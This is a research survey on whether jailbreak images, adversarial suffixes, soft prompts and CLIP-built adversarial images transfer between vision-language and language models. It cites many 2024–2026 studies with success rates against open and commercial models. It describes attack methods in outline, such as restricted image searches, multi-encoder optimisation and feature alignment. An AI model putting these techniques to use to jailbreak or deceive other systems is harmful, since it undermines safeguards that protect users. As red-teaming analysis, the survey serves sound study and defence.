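An attacker will rarely have eight near-copies of a target. But a company that lightly retrains an open model and keeps the result private could be exposed, because an attacker could make near-copies by retraining the same open model several times. It is unclear how light the retraining would have to be. Schaeffer and colleagues call the near-copies "highly similar" and acknowledge that they have no mathematical definition of the term.

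### What the failure can and cannot show

Schaeffer and colleagues explicitly leave open the possibility that transferable image jailbreaks exist. They used one kind of search and lacked the computing power to try more sophisticated ones. Their search could clearly jailbreak any model it had access to, unlike the failed text searches that Schwinn and colleagues describe, which often could not jailbreak even the model under attack. But nothing in the search favoured images that would work on models outside the source group.

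The researchers suspect that the search had too much freedom. A well-known text attack chooses 20 tokens from a vocabulary of up to 160,000, which allows about 10¹⁰⁴ strings. The number of possible images at their resolution has nearly 1.9 million digits. With so many options, the search can find an image that exploits peculiarities of the source model and has no effect on other models. They conclude that better transfer may require restricting the image, because adding source models doesn't constrain the search enough.

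Attacks on image classifiers transfer even though the photographs they alter also have more than 100,000 dimensions, so the number of possible inputs cannot fully explain why image jailbreaks failed to transfer. The goals also differ, since a classifier attack has to change one label, while a jailbreak has to keep the language model producing a harmful answer over many tokens. Of the earlier attacks on vision-language models that Schaeffer and colleagues list as transferring, several aimed only to change what the model describes.

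An earlier paper by Niu and colleagues had reported transferable image jailbreaks. Schaeffer and colleagues give several possible reasons why their own results differ. Niu and colleagues counted any reply that did not begin with a listed refusal phrase as a success, so even nonsense could count. They also did not report how often requests succeeded without the attack. Their success rate on LLaVA, about 25%, is close to what Schaeffer and colleagues measured on their own models with no attack. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave LLaVA a request from one of the published examples without any image, it produced almost the same answer.

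### Models that turn images into tokens

Most of the models above attach an image encoder to a finished language model. Meta's Chameleon models instead convert each image into 1,024 discrete tokens and process them the same way as text. *Gradient-based Jailbreak Images for Multimodal Fusion Models* (Rando, Korevaar and colleagues, 2024) tested whether jailbreak images built against the 7-billion-parameter Chameleon model transfer to the 30-billion-parameter version and to a LLaVA model, which has a separate image encoder.

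The best image made the small model give unsafe answers to 72.5% of 80 requests not used to build it, compared with 2.5% without an attack. On the larger Chameleon model, no image produced an unsafe answer. On LLaVA, the rate rose from 8.8% to 10.0%, which is one more unsafe answer out of 80.

The 72.5% overstates how strong the image was. The conversion to tokens blocks a gradient search, so the researchers had replaced it with a continuous approximation. In a related test with a separate image for each request, images of the same type succeeded 70% of the time with the approximation and never with the real conversion, so their failure on other models is unsurprising. A second type of image succeeded 47.5% of the time with the real conversion and also failed to transfer, which is better evidence that these attacks don't carry over between models.

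The larger Chameleon model was also an unusually hard target, since it refused 98.8% of the requests without any attack. LLaVA is a more informative comparison because text optimised against the same small Chameleon model raised LLaVA's rate from 8.8% to 41.3%, so it was vulnerable to transferred attacks, but not to these images. However, the text attack was erratic, and a version optimised on twice as many requests reached only 7.5%.

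Chameleon lacks the usual kind of projector, so differences between projectors cannot explain every failure. Rando and colleagues suggest that future attacks may need to restrict their search to transfer better.

### A counterexample from 2026

Later researchers worked directly on transfer. *Align is not Enough* (2025) optimises an image and a text suffix together, with a strategy meant to help both transfer to other models. *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (Cui, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports the clearest success. A single image built against one source model, Qwen2-VL, raised the average attack success rate on AdvBench across five other open models from 6.0% without an attack to 52.2%.

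The attack also adds wording to each request, and this wording alone is enough to jailbreak some models. Cui and colleagues measured its effect separately on AdvBench for the source and four of the five targets:

| Model | No attack | Added wording only | Added wording and image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL (source) | 0.4% | 10.2% | 72.7% |
| Qwen-VL-Chat | 1.9% | 10.4% | 71.9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 0.0% | 0.4% | 35.8% |
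| LLaVA-1.6 | 21.4% | 91.2% | 92.9% |
| GLM-4.1V | 2.1% | 2.1% | 30.0% |

The image contributes almost nothing on LLaVA-1.6. On the other three targets, the average rises from 4% with the wording alone to 46% with the image. Two of these targets come from the same developer as the source model, but the third, GLM-4.1V, belongs to an unrelated family, and its whole 28-point increase depends on the image. This result contradicts any general claim that image jailbreaks do not transfer between vision-language models.

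This result is still compatible with what Schaeffer and colleagues found. Cui and colleagues also tested an older method that optimises an image and a text suffix without special measures for transfer. It succeeded on 70% of the AdvBench requests on the source model but averaged 5.2% on the other models, slightly below the rate with no attack. The transfer failure that Schaeffer and colleagues reported therefore recurred on mostly different models.

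Cui and colleagues' own attack differs mainly in that it restricts which images the search can produce and rewards answers with the right meaning instead of one exact wording. Without the restrictions, the image still worked on 63% of requests to the source model, but its average success rate on the three targets other than LLaVA-1.6 fell from 46% to 13%. This supports the suspicion that unrestricted searches exploit peculiarities of the source model. The restricted images contain shapes that look like letters, and Cui and colleagues argue that these transfer because vision-language models all learn to read text in pictures. If so, the models share a response to patterns that a person can partly recognise, unlike the faint noise that fools a classifier.

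One model, Qwen-VL-Chat, appears in both studies. None of the images that Schaeffer and colleagues built against other models worked on it, but the image built against Qwen2-VL raised its rate from 1.9% to 71.9%. The change of method is a likely reason, but Qwen2-VL is also more closely related to Qwen-VL-Chat than the earlier source models were.

The effect was smaller on three commercial models, GPT-4.1-nano, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Claude 3 Haiku. Their average rate rose from 20% to 32% on a set of requests that excluded the most harmful ones. All three were small models by their developers' standards. Among open models, the image generally transferred less well to larger targets, though using a larger source model improved transfer.

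The replies counted as successes also seem to have been fairly useful to an attacker. A second judge rated the AdvBench replies from 0 to 1 for how specific and convincing they were. The averages were 0.79 for LLaVA-1.6, 0.27 for Qwen2.5-VL and 0.19 for GLM-4.1V, including replies to failed attacks. If the replies to failed attacks scored close to 0, the successful ones averaged roughly 0.6 to 0.85.

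### Higher rates on newer models

In *Jailbreak Connectivity*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) report still higher rates on more recent models. Images they built against Qwen3-VL succeeded on 70% of requests when tried on InternVL3.5 and 79% on Gemma 3. Harmful requests in plain text succeeded only about 5% of the time. In a separate test of universality, a single image worked on 34 of 40 new requests on Qwen3-VL and 22 of 40 on InternVL3.5.

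These results do not count as transfer in the strict sense, because each attack was built using the target's own replies. The researchers trained two small classifiers per target on those replies to predict how it would respond, and used the predictions to guide the search. The attacker never needed the target's weights. When the researchers removed one of the two classifiers, the rates fell to between 39% and 56%. They did not report a test with both removed.

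Zhang and colleagues' comparison with *FORCE* (2025) is more relevant. *FORCE* does not use such classifiers, and it aims to reduce an image's reliance on features peculiar to the source model. In their tests, it succeeded on 73% of requests on the source model, 66% on InternVL3.5 and 75% on Gemma 3. That would be stronger transfer than Cui and colleagues found, but Gemma 3 may simply be easier to jailbreak, since both attacks did better on it than on the model they were built against. The comparison also includes no rates for an ordinary image.

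The baselines also differ between the studies. Zhang and colleagues used AdvBench and MM-SafetyBench, which covers 13 kinds of prohibited request. On MM-SafetyBench, Cui and colleagues measured an average baseline of 35% across their five targets without any attack, compared with 5% for plain text here. Different models, judges and ways of presenting the requests could all contribute to this gap, so the two attacks cannot be ranked by success rate.

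Zhang and colleagues also tested whether successful images form a connected region. They found two images that jailbroke Qwen3-VL and tried 21 evenly spaced blends along the straight line between them. Only 12 worked, and the failures were concentrated in the middle. They then searched for a curved path between the same two images, and all 21 points they sampled along it worked.

The successful images therefore lie in a region rather than at isolated points, but this region is less regular than the one Tramèr and colleagues sampled in their fully connected digit classifier, where 99% of random points between the directions fooled the source model. The experiment connects two attacks with a curve, which has only one dimension, so it doesn't measure how many independent directions surround them.

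## Attacks on inputs compared with attacks on internal representations

In *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (October 2025), Gupta and colleagues proposed a single explanation for why altered photographs and some text jailbreaks transfer between models, while the image jailbreaks in the forty-model study almost never did. They distinguish data-space attacks, which change the input, from representation-space attacks, which change the vectors a model computes internally. On their account, data-space attacks can transfer, but representation-space attacks transfer only if the two models arrange their internal vectors in the same way.

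A data-space attack changes the input a model receives, while a representation-space attack overwrites numbers in the middle of the model's computation. Anyone who runs the model can carry out the second kind, unlike someone who only types into a chatbot. *Feature Space Perturbations Yield More Transferable Adversarial Examples* (Inkawhich, 2019) describes a data-space attack despite its title, because the target model receives an ordinary image file. The attack alters photographs to shift a classifier's internal features. On targeted attacks, where the attacker chooses which wrong label the model should give, it beat competition-winning methods by more than 30%.

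### Two networks that compute the same function

Gupta and colleagues begin with a proof for a very simple case. Network A turns an input x into a vector φ(x) of H numbers and outputs the inner product of this vector and a weight vector w. Network B stores the same vectors rotated by a matrix Q, as Q⁻¹φ(x). Its weights, Qᵀw, undo the rotation, so both networks give the same output for every input.

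Suppose network A computes two internal numbers and outputs the first. Network B computes the same two numbers in the opposite order and outputs the second. Any change to the input has the same effect on both outputs, so attacks on the input transfer perfectly. But if an attacker adds 1 to the first internal number, network A's output rises by 1 and network B's stays the same, so the attack does not transfer.

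In general, adding a vector δ to the internal vector changes network A's output by w · δ and network B's by w · (Qδ). The attack has the same effect on both networks only if w · δ = w · (Qδ).

For a limit on the length of δ, the strongest attack on network A points along w. The share of its effect that carries over to network B is the transfer ratio

R = (w · Qw) / ‖w‖²,

which is the cosine of the angle between w and its rotated copy. If Q is a small rotation, R is close to 1. If Q is a random rotation, Qw points in a random direction, and R behaves like one coordinate of a random vector of length 1. Its mean is 0, so the attack is as likely to push network B's output the wrong way as the right way.

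The squares of the H coordinates of such a vector add up to 1, so a typical coordinate is about 1/√H in size. More exactly, the expected size of R is about √(2/(πH)). With H = 4,096, a common width for language models of about 8 billion parameters, this is 0.012. An attacker would need roughly 80 times the original budget to have the full effect on network B, and the sign would be wrong half the time.

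Quadrupling H only halves the expected size of R, but the chance of strong transfer falls exponentially as H grows. The probability that R is at least t in size is no more than 2exp(−(H − 1)t²/2). The chance that at least a tenth of the effect carries over is therefore at most 1.2% with 1,024 dimensions and about 3 in a billion with 4,096.

The proof establishes that two models can behave identically and still have unrelated weaknesses to internal changes. The half about inputs is true by construction, because the two networks compute the same function. That half doesn't explain why attacks transfer between networks that have learned somewhat different functions, and the digits with marked central pixels show that attacks sometimes fail to transfer between such networks. A random rotation is also an extreme case, and Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that real networks may differ in other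 ways, for example because they started from different random values or were trained on the data in a different order.

### Four experiments on trained models

The cleanest experiment used ten image classifiers with the same architecture, ResNet18. Gupta and colleagues built universal attacks, which are single changes intended to work on many pictures. Changes to the pixels worked about as well on the other classifiers as on the source classifier, the one used to build the attack, or slightly worse. Changes to internal vectors were as effective as pixel changes on the source classifier but had little effect on the others, whichever layer the researchers attacked. Because the models and the task were the same in both cases, the difference must come from where the attacker made the change.

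For language models, Gupta and colleagues used soft prompts, which are sets of learned vectors (80 in this case) that the attacker inserts where the vectors for a text prompt would normally go. They trained each soft prompt to make a model comply with harmful requests, using eight models of 1 to 14 billion parameters. They could test it only on models whose vectors had the same length. Soft prompts that worked on their source model almost never worked on another. However, Gupta and colleagues list as a limitation that the search was unstable and its success on the source model depended heavily on the random starting point. Soft prompts that failed on their source model can't be used to measure transfer.

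In a third experiment, Gupta and colleagues returned to data-space attacks. They built eight text suffixes to jailbreak vision-language models, each against two of 16 models, and tested each suffix on the other 14 without any image. All eight transferred to some models, but success on individual targets ranged from 0 to 100%. Successful suffixes often produced harmful answers unlike those used to build them. The researchers infer that these suffixes override the model's instructions in general instead of forcing it to begin its answer in a particular way.

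The 16 models came from Prismatic, the same suite as most of those in the forty-model study, so unusual targets do not explain the contrast with the failed image jailbreaks. However, some targets probably contained the same language model as a source, and without an image such systems are nearly copies of each other. At least some attacks did transfer between different language models, since a suffix built against two Mistral-based systems also drew harmful answers from one based on Google's Gemma.

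The last experiment tested whether internal attacks transfer between models that arrange their vectors alike. Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama 3 model with 3 billion parameters on three public datasets and saved each run at four points, which gave 13 versions including the original. Soft prompts now transferred consistently, and many worked as well on other versions as on the version they were trained on.

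The researchers compared the models' internal vectors for 100 texts in two ways. The average cosine compares the two models' vectors for the same text, coordinate by coordinate. Centered Kernel Alignment (CKA) is a score from 0 to 1 for how similarly two models arrange the same inputs internally. It compares two tables, one for each model, of the inner products between every pair of input vectors.

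| Pairs of models | Average cosine | CKA | Soft prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned versions of one model | above 0.9 | above 0.99 | usually transferred |
| Independently developed models | below 0.05 | about 0.4 to 0.99 | mostly failed |

Some independent pairs had a CKA as high as 0.99 but almost no cosine similarity. In the proof, networks A and B have a CKA of exactly 1 even when the transfer ratio is close to 0, because rotating all of a model's vectors leaves the inner products between them unchanged. A high CKA therefore does not establish that an internal attack will transfer.

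The score of 0.99 may also exaggerate how alike the models are. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) show in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that the CKA of two unrelated models rises with the number of dimensions per input. In 4,096 dimensions, 100 random vectors are all nearly perpendicular to one another, so any two such sets produce similar tables of inner products. The formula that Gupta and colleagues print would give two unrelated sets a score of about 0.98. Language models don't spread their vectors so evenly, and the pairs that scored 0.4 show that the score expected by chance can be much lower for real models. The printed formula also omits the centering step, without which a large offset common to all the vectors in each model pushes the score towards 1.

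Another weakness of the comparison between the 13 versions and the independent models is that the fine-tuned versions have similar behaviour as well as similar internal coordinates, and either could explain why soft prompts transfer between them. A better test would rotate the internal vectors of one version and adjust its weights to match, as in the proof. Its answers would stay the same, so if soft prompts stopped working on it, the change in coordinates would have to be the reason. Gupta and colleagues mention randomly reshuffling weights as a possible defence.

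A later version of the paper, *Understanding Adversarial Transfer Across Modalities*, reports that aligning the models' representations restores transfer and calls this alignment "the key mechanism". The October version more cautiously describes alignment as one property that is enough for transfer and says that others might be too.

### Applying the explanation to images

Gupta and colleagues classify image jailbreaks as attacks on internal representations, although altering pixels changes the input and so makes them look like data-space attacks, which ought to transfer. Their reason is that each projector converts image vectors in its own way, so the same altered image reaches two language models as unrelated vectors. In the later version, they contrast this with text, which they describe as entering through a shared tokenizer. That is only loosely true, because Llama, Mistral and Gemma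 models divide text into tokens differently and each has its own vectors for them.

The proof does not support this extra step. Network B stores its vectors in different coordinates from network A, but its weights compensate, so changes to the input transfer perfectly. The language model in a vision-language model has likewise learned to use the vectors from its own projector. Attacks on pixels also transfer between image classifiers, even though their internal coordinates differ. Different coordinates alone therefore cannot explain the failures. The projectors must also respond to different patterns in an altered image, so that a change with a large effect on one system has little effect on another.

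Gupta and colleagues fed the systems 100 CIFAR-10 pictures and measured similarity at several stages. Just after the projector, no two systems had similar vectors by cosine, but by the last layer of the language model, systems built on the same language model were highly similar again. CKA was already high after the projector for some groups of systems. One would expect a low cosine and a high CKA if the projectors extracted the same information and stored it in different coordinates, but a high CKA from 100 pictures could also be partly due to chance. The pictures were unaltered, so the measurements don't show how the projectors respond to an attack.

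Gupta and colleagues then bypassed the encoder and projector. Using only the language model, they searched for a harmful change to the vectors it normally receives from the projector, and inserted the result at the same point in other systems. These attacks transferred. They conclude that the language models are similar enough for attacks to transfer and that the projector is what stops image jailbreaks.

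This result seems to conflict with the soft-prompt experiment, because soft prompts enter a language model at the same point as the projector's vectors and did not transfer between independent models. Most likely, the systems in the later test had language models with a common origin, like the 13 fine-tuned versions. If so, the later test supports the explanation only for systems that share a language model. It fits the forty-model study, where sharing a language model made a target no easier to jailbreak with an image. Because the later test bypassed both the projector and the encoder, it can't separate their effects. The failed attack between one-stage and two-stage models is better evidence about the projector, because both models had the same encoder.

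Image jailbreaks have also transferred between systems with different projectors, although those differences may make transfer harder. For example, the image that Cui and colleagues built against Qwen2-VL raised the success rate on GLM-4.1V. They argue that earlier searches failed because rewarding one exact wording makes success depend on tiny image details that matter only to the source model.

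Gupta and colleagues note three ways in which earlier successful image attacks differed from the ones that failed. Some used recognisable content, some only provoked generally toxic text, and others targeted one request at a time. They could not say which difference mattered. The image from Cui and colleagues makes models answer many requests, so the second and third differences can't explain its success. It contains letter-like shapes, so recognisable content is the most likely explanation of the three, though Cui and colleagues also changed the search in other ways.

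Gupta and colleagues did not test the Chameleon models, which lack the usual kind of projector, but they suspect these models also represent images in different ways.

The internal similarity of models may also matter for text attacks. *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (Angell et al., 2026) reports that persona jailbreaks transfer far more often than cipher jailbreaks, and attributes this to representations that the models share. If this explanation is right, a text attack transfers between two models only if they process the text similarly.

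### Whether models' representations are converging

Some researchers believe that models' internal representations are becoming more alike as models grow. Gupta and colleagues suggest that attacks on these representations could therefore one day transfer widely, but they did not measure how a model's size affects similarity or transfer.

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that networks trained on different data, for different tasks and even on different kinds of input are converging on a common statistical model of reality. It gives several reasons to expect this: fewer representations suit a model that must solve many tasks, a larger model is more likely to find the best one, and deep networks tend toward simple solutions.

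To test the hypothesis, Huh and colleagues measured how often two models agree on an input's nearest neighbours, the inputs that a model represents most similarly to it. Among 78 vision models, those that did well on a range of tasks agreed with one another more than weaker models did. The researchers also compared vision models with language models, using Wikipedia pictures and their captions. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its neighbours for the captions matched a vision model's neighbours for the pictures.

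The agreement was still low, reaching only 0.16 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Huh and colleagues leave open whether this is strong alignment obscured by noise or poor alignment. They compared each input's ten nearest neighbours among about a thousand inputs, and the models shared 1.6 of the ten on average, compared with 0.1 by chance. Captions omit much of what a picture shows, which limits how closely the models could agree, and more detailed captions raised the score.

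Complete convergence in this sense would not by itself make internal attacks transfer. Huh and colleagues define a representation's structure by the inner products between inputs, which stay the same under any rotation. Networks A and B have fully converged by this definition, but an internal attack on one still fails on the other if the rotation between them is random. An attacker would have to work out the rotation to transfer the attack.

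Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, show that something similar is possible for text embeddings, the single vectors that search systems use to represent whole passages. They trained a network to translate one model's embeddings into another's, using a million texts embedded by each model, with no text in common. For most pairs of models, the two vectors for the same text were nearly perpendicular before translation, with cosines between −0.03 and 0.04. After translation, the cosines were between 0.74 and 0.92, and the correct vector was the closest of 8,192 candidates in 82% to 100% of cases.

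Three of the five models in this comparison were built on BERT, an older language model, and their vectors had cosine similarities of 0.38 to 0.68 without any translation. This fits the result for the 13 fine-tuned versions, since models with a common origin seem to keep some of the same coordinates.

The translation was less reliable on unfamiliar material. Jha and colleagues trained the translator on search queries and Wikipedia answers, then tested it on medical records. For one pair of models, the correct record ranked first only 1% of the time, although the average cosine similarity was still 0.82. All the vectors from one embedding model can point in roughly the same direction, so a high cosine similarity does not prove that the translation is accurate. To transfer a jailbreak, an attacker would need an accurate translation of the vectors inside a language model, not of finished embeddings.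 Jha and colleagues used their translator only to extract private information from stored embeddings.

Researchers disagree about how much convergence there is. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence "already overwhelming" but finds no consensus on what models are converging to. Gröger and colleagues are more sceptical. Larger models have wider layers, which raises CKA scores by chance. They also have more layers, which raises the scores further because researchers usually report the best match between any two layers. To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues repeatedly shuffled one model's inputs so that the pairs no longer matched, then measured how far the real score exceeded the shuffled scores.

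They applied this correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models. The correlation between CKA and the language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation between nearest-neighbour agreement and ability stayed near 0.85. They conclude that models are becoming more alike in which inputs they place close together, but not in the distances between those inputs. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) objects that the two measures differ in more than scale, because CKA compares distances and nearest-neighbour agreement only compares relations between inputs.

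The correction itself may hide real convergence. Shi, Han and colleagues (*From Plato to Aristotle*, 2026) found that in one family of language models, the correction turned a rising CKA trend into a falling one. They could predict this drop from the properties of each model separately, so it need not reflect any loss of similarity between models. The problem arises when researchers correct the best score over all layers. When Shi and colleagues compared fixed layers, halfway through the model or at the end, the corrected CKA still rose with language model size. They regard convergence of the whole arrangement as an open question.

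Which of these views is right affects whether internal attacks transfer between models. If two models converged on the same distances between all inputs, their internal vectors would differ only by a rotation, a reflection and a shift, and that transformation would carry any internal attack from one model to the other. If they agree only on nearest neighbours, a mapping between them could match similar texts correctly and still distort the small change that makes an attack work. Huh, Gröger and their colleagues measured convergence on ordinary pictures and texts, so their results don't show whether models also respond alike to altered ones.

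## Images built against open encoders and tested on vision-language models

The most direct evidence on whether adversarial images transfer from classifiers to generative models comes from attacks on CLIP, a pair of encoders, one for images and one for text, that OpenAI released in 2021. CLIP can act as a classifier but cannot write text, and many vision-language models contain its image encoder or a similar one. Researchers can use CLIP alone to build an adversarial image, then test whether the image also misleads a model that generates text.

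### How an attack on an encoder can reach the language model

*Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (Fox, Buchanan and Papadopoulos, 2025) describes how CLIP learned from 400 million pictures and captions collected from the internet. The model turns each picture and caption into a vector, and training moved the vectors of matching pairs closer together than those of other pairs. To classify a picture, CLIP compares its vector with the vectors of sentences such as "a photo of a dog" and "a photo of a cat" and picks the closest.

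Suppose CLIP gives a picture of a dog a cosine similarity of 0.30 with a sentence about a dog and 0.20 with a sentence about a cat. If an attacker alters the pixels until the cat sentence is closer, CLIP labels the picture a cat. A language model that receives its image vectors from the same encoder may then describe a cat. This isn't certain, because the language model usually receives a separate vector for each small patch of the picture, while CLIP classifies with a single summary vector.

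*Grounding-Driven Attack* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) gives two conditions for this kind of transfer. The altered image must change the output of the target's encoder, and that change must pass through the projector and language model and alter the reply. If the target contains the source encoder, any change in that encoder's output carries over automatically. If the encoders differ, transfer requires them to share a weakness, as it does for two separately trained classifiers.

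An image that fools the encoder can still fail to mislead the full vision-language model. LLaVA and OpenFlamingo both use the CLIP ViT-L/14 encoder, but images that Zhang and colleagues built against this encoder misled OpenFlamingo in 99.8% of cases and LLaVA in 55.4%.

One reason may be that the encoder and the language model rely on different parts of a picture. The researchers identified the most important fifth of the patches for the CLIP encoder and for LLaVA. Of the patches in either set, only 11% were in both, which is the overlap expected from two randomly chosen fifths (4% of all patches in both sets, out of 36% in at least one). Attention maps are only a rough guide to what a model uses, but these show no sign that the patches CLIP emphasises determine LLaVA's reply.

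### Early tests on open models

In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Large Vision-Language Models* (2023), Zhao, Pang and colleagues built images against CLIP and a related model, BLIP, and tested them on six systems. They wanted each system to give a description the attacker had chosen, for example by describing a picture of an armchair as a sketch of a sports car. They limited the changes to 8/255, meaning that each colour value of a pixel could shift by up to 8 steps on a scale of 0 to 255.

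The researchers used CLIP's text encoders to score how similar each reply was to the chosen description, and did not report success rates. Replies to unaltered pictures scored between 0.39 and 0.46. The better of the two transfer attacks raised the score to 0.76 on BLIP, 0.70 on UniDiffuser, 0.54 on BLIP-2 and 0.52 on MiniGPT-4. The score rose only from 0.46 to 0.48 on Img2Prompt and from 0.39 to 0.40 on LLaVA. LLaVA's encoder also belongs to the CLIP family, so a related encoder was not enough for the attack to transfer well.

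Zhao and colleagues then refined the images by repeatedly querying the targets. This raised LLaVA's score to 0.54, but the refined attack no longer relies on transfer alone.

One of their two transfer attacks moved the image's vector towards that of the chosen sentence, and the other moved it towards that of an artificial picture of the scene. Aiming at the sentence worked far better on the source encoder. On one CLIP encoder, images altered this way had a similarity of 0.57 with the sentence, compared with 0.31 for the artificial picture. But aiming at the picture transferred better to all six target models. If an altered photograph matches a sentence better than a picture of the scene does, it probably does so because of peculiarities of the source encoder.

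### Success on commercial models

Later attacks reached much higher success rates. In *Transferable and Stealthy Adversarial Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models*, Yao, Zhu and Zhang (2026) built images against three CLIP encoders and asked each target model to describe them in 30 words. To succeed, an altered image had to get a description similar to the target's description of a goal picture chosen by the attacker. GPT-4o rated how similar the two descriptions were.

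Their attack uses a diffusion image generator to add features of the target image step by step while keeping the altered image natural-looking. It sets no fixed limit on how much each pixel can change. It succeeded in 78.6% of cases on GPT-5, 75.8% on Gemini 2.5 Flash and 81.4% on Grok-4, compared with 85.1% on the open model MiniGPT-4. It succeeded in only 21.8% of cases on Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

An attack can work well without the diffusion generator. FOA, an earlier attack with an ordinary perturbation budget of 16/255, reached 75.8% on GPT-5 and 80.0% on Grok-4. In the same comparison, the 2023 method of Zhao and colleagues reached 3.0% on GPT-5 and 8.9% on MiniGPT-4, so the large increase since 2023 comes at least partly from better attacks.

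When Yao and colleagues asked the models whether an image looked manipulated, GPT-5 flagged all of the FOA images and 82% of those from the new attack. Claude 3.5 Sonnet flagged none of either, despite its resistance. GPT-5 could therefore misdescribe an image that it would have flagged as manipulated if asked.

*Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment* (2026) also tests commercial models released that year. Its method, *PRAF-Attack*, succeeded in 69.2% of cases on Claude 4.6 and 76.5% on Claude 4.7. The 21.8% rate for Claude 3.5 Sonnet came from a different attack, so these much higher rates don't establish that newer versions of Claude are easier to mislead.

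In *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, Yuan, Mao and colleagues (2026) tested images built against three CLIP encoders on 15 models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash. Their attack outperformed earlier ones on every closed model, with the largest improvement, 12.3%, on Claude Opus 4.6. In *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, Jia, Qin and colleagues (2026) report a further improvement on closed models with an extended version of FOA. The extended version matches local patterns as well as whole images and varies brightness and colour balance during the search, so that the result depends less on any one encoder.

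### A benchmark with much less transfer

Zhang and colleagues found far lower rates when they tested images built against a single CLIP encoder on six open and two commercial models. Their attack succeeds if the model's description is wrong in any way. Another vision-language model judges whether the description could reasonably apply to the original picture.

The attack succeeded in 55.4% of cases on LLaVA, which uses the source encoder. On Qwen2.5-VL, InternVL3, BLIP-2 and Kimi-VL, which use other encoders, it succeeded in 33% to 41% of cases. The rates on GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash were 16.6% and 12.4%.

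Even these figures may overstate transfer, because the description test includes no error rate for unaltered pictures. The least successful attack still scored 13% to 21% on the open models other than OpenFlamingo. If ordinary mistakes account for most of those scores, the attack on the two commercial models had little effect on their descriptions.

In a separate test that did include a baseline, the researchers asked the models to sort CIFAR-10 pictures into ten classes. The attack raised GPT-4o's error rate from 2.2% to 32.0% and Gemini's from 8.0% to 31.8%, so some transfer occurred even with one source encoder.

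They also tested GPT-4.1 on 100 chest X-rays and report a success rate of 61%, counting every wrong diagnosis as a success. But they give no error rate for the unaltered X-rays. The images were evenly divided among four diagnoses, so random guessing would be wrong 75% of the time. The experiment shows that GPT-4.1 can give a confident wrong diagnosis for an altered X-ray, but it doesn't show how often the alteration caused the error.

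Zhang and colleagues then ran a stronger version of the attack on the commercial models, using three CLIP encoders and randomly varying the image during the search. The success rate rose to 80.0% on GPT-4o and 66.8% on Gemini 2.0 Flash, and was 81.7% on GPT-5.4.

The table compares the main description tests. All budgets use the maximum norm.

| Study | Source models | Budget | Attacker's goal | Measure of success | Result on targets |
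|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | CLIP and BLIP | 8/255 | A chosen description | Similarity score, with no success threshold | MiniGPT-4: 0.42 to 0.52; LLaVA: 0.39 to 0.40 |
| Yao and colleagues | Three CLIP encoders | No fixed pixel limit | The description of a goal picture | GPT-4o rates similarity at 0.3 or more | GPT-5: 78.6%; Gemini 2.5 Flash: 75.8%; Grok-4: 81.4%; Claude 3.5 Sonnet: 21.8% |
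| Yuan and colleagues | Three CLIP encoders | 16/255 | The description of a goal picture | GPT-4o rates similarity above 0.5 | Claude Opus 4.6: 12.3% improvement on the best earlier attack |
| Zhang and colleagues, basic version | One CLIP encoder | 8/255 on average | Any wrong description | A judge finds that the description does not fit the original | LLaVA: 55.4%; InternVL3: 41.2%; GPT-4o: 16.6%; Gemini 2.0 Flash: 12.4% |
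| Zhang and colleagues, stronger version | Three CLIP encoders | 8/255 on average | Any wrong description | The same | GPT-4o: 80.0%; Gemini 2.0 Flash: 66.8%; GPT-5.4: 81.7% |

The budget in the last two rows is an average because the attack allows larger changes to the objects named in a caption than to the background. With the default settings, if those objects filled a fifth of the picture evenly, their pixels could shift by up to 33.6/255. On the open models, this uneven allocation raised the success rate by about 6 or 7 points.

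None of these studies counts independent adversarial directions, so even the highest success rates leave the size of the shared regions unknown.

### Why the rates differ so much

Adversarial images transfer more easily when the source and target share an encoder. Zhang and colleagues tested this by attacking LLaVA with images built against different encoders. Images built against LLaVA's own encoder succeeded in 55.4% of cases. The rate fell to 36.6% with a smaller CLIP encoder, 34.2% with SigLIP, which also learned from images and captions, and 19.6% with DINOv2, which learned from images alone. The DINOv2 rate is close to that of the weakest attacks, so these results give little reason to expect that an image built against an arbitrary vision model will mislead a vision-language model.

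The developers of GPT-4o and Gemini have not published the designs of their image encoders, so outsiders cannot tell how closely those encoders resemble CLIP. But resemblance cannot explain the whole disagreement, because the success rate against the same model, GPT-4o, rose from 16.6% to 80.0%.

The budget has a smaller effect. Doubling it from 8/255 to 16/255 raised the basic attack's success rate on LLaVA from 55% to 66%, but the rate on GPT-4o and Gemini was still only about 20%. When Yao and colleagues tested their attack without the diffusion generator, reducing the budget from 16/255 to 12/255 lowered the success rate on GPT-5 from 75.5% to 65.5%. A ten-point difference matters, but it is much smaller than the gap between the studies.

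Given the attackers' goals, the gap should run the other way. Making a model give one particular description should be harder than making it give any wrong description, yet the low rates come from the easier goal. A specific goal may help the search by giving it a natural picture to imitate, whereas a search that only moves away from the original has many ways to exploit a single encoder. However, the stronger version of the benchmark attack reached 80% without a specific goal.

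Lenient scoring probably raises some of the high rates. On the scale that Yao and colleagues gave GPT-4o, a rating between 0.3 and 0.5 means two descriptions have a related theme but are not very similar. A description of a zebra could therefore count as a success when the target image showed a horse. Yuan and colleagues required a rating above 0.5, which on the same scale would mean both descriptions share a main subject.

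But the low threshold cannot explain most of the successes. Under the same scoring, the 2023 method had a success rate of at most 3.0% on the four commercial models, so unrelated descriptions rarely passed. Yao and colleagues also recalculated their results excluding replies that mentioned signs of manipulation, such as noise or an overlay. The rate on GPT-5 fell from 78.6% to 62.8%, still far above the basic benchmark result for GPT-4o.

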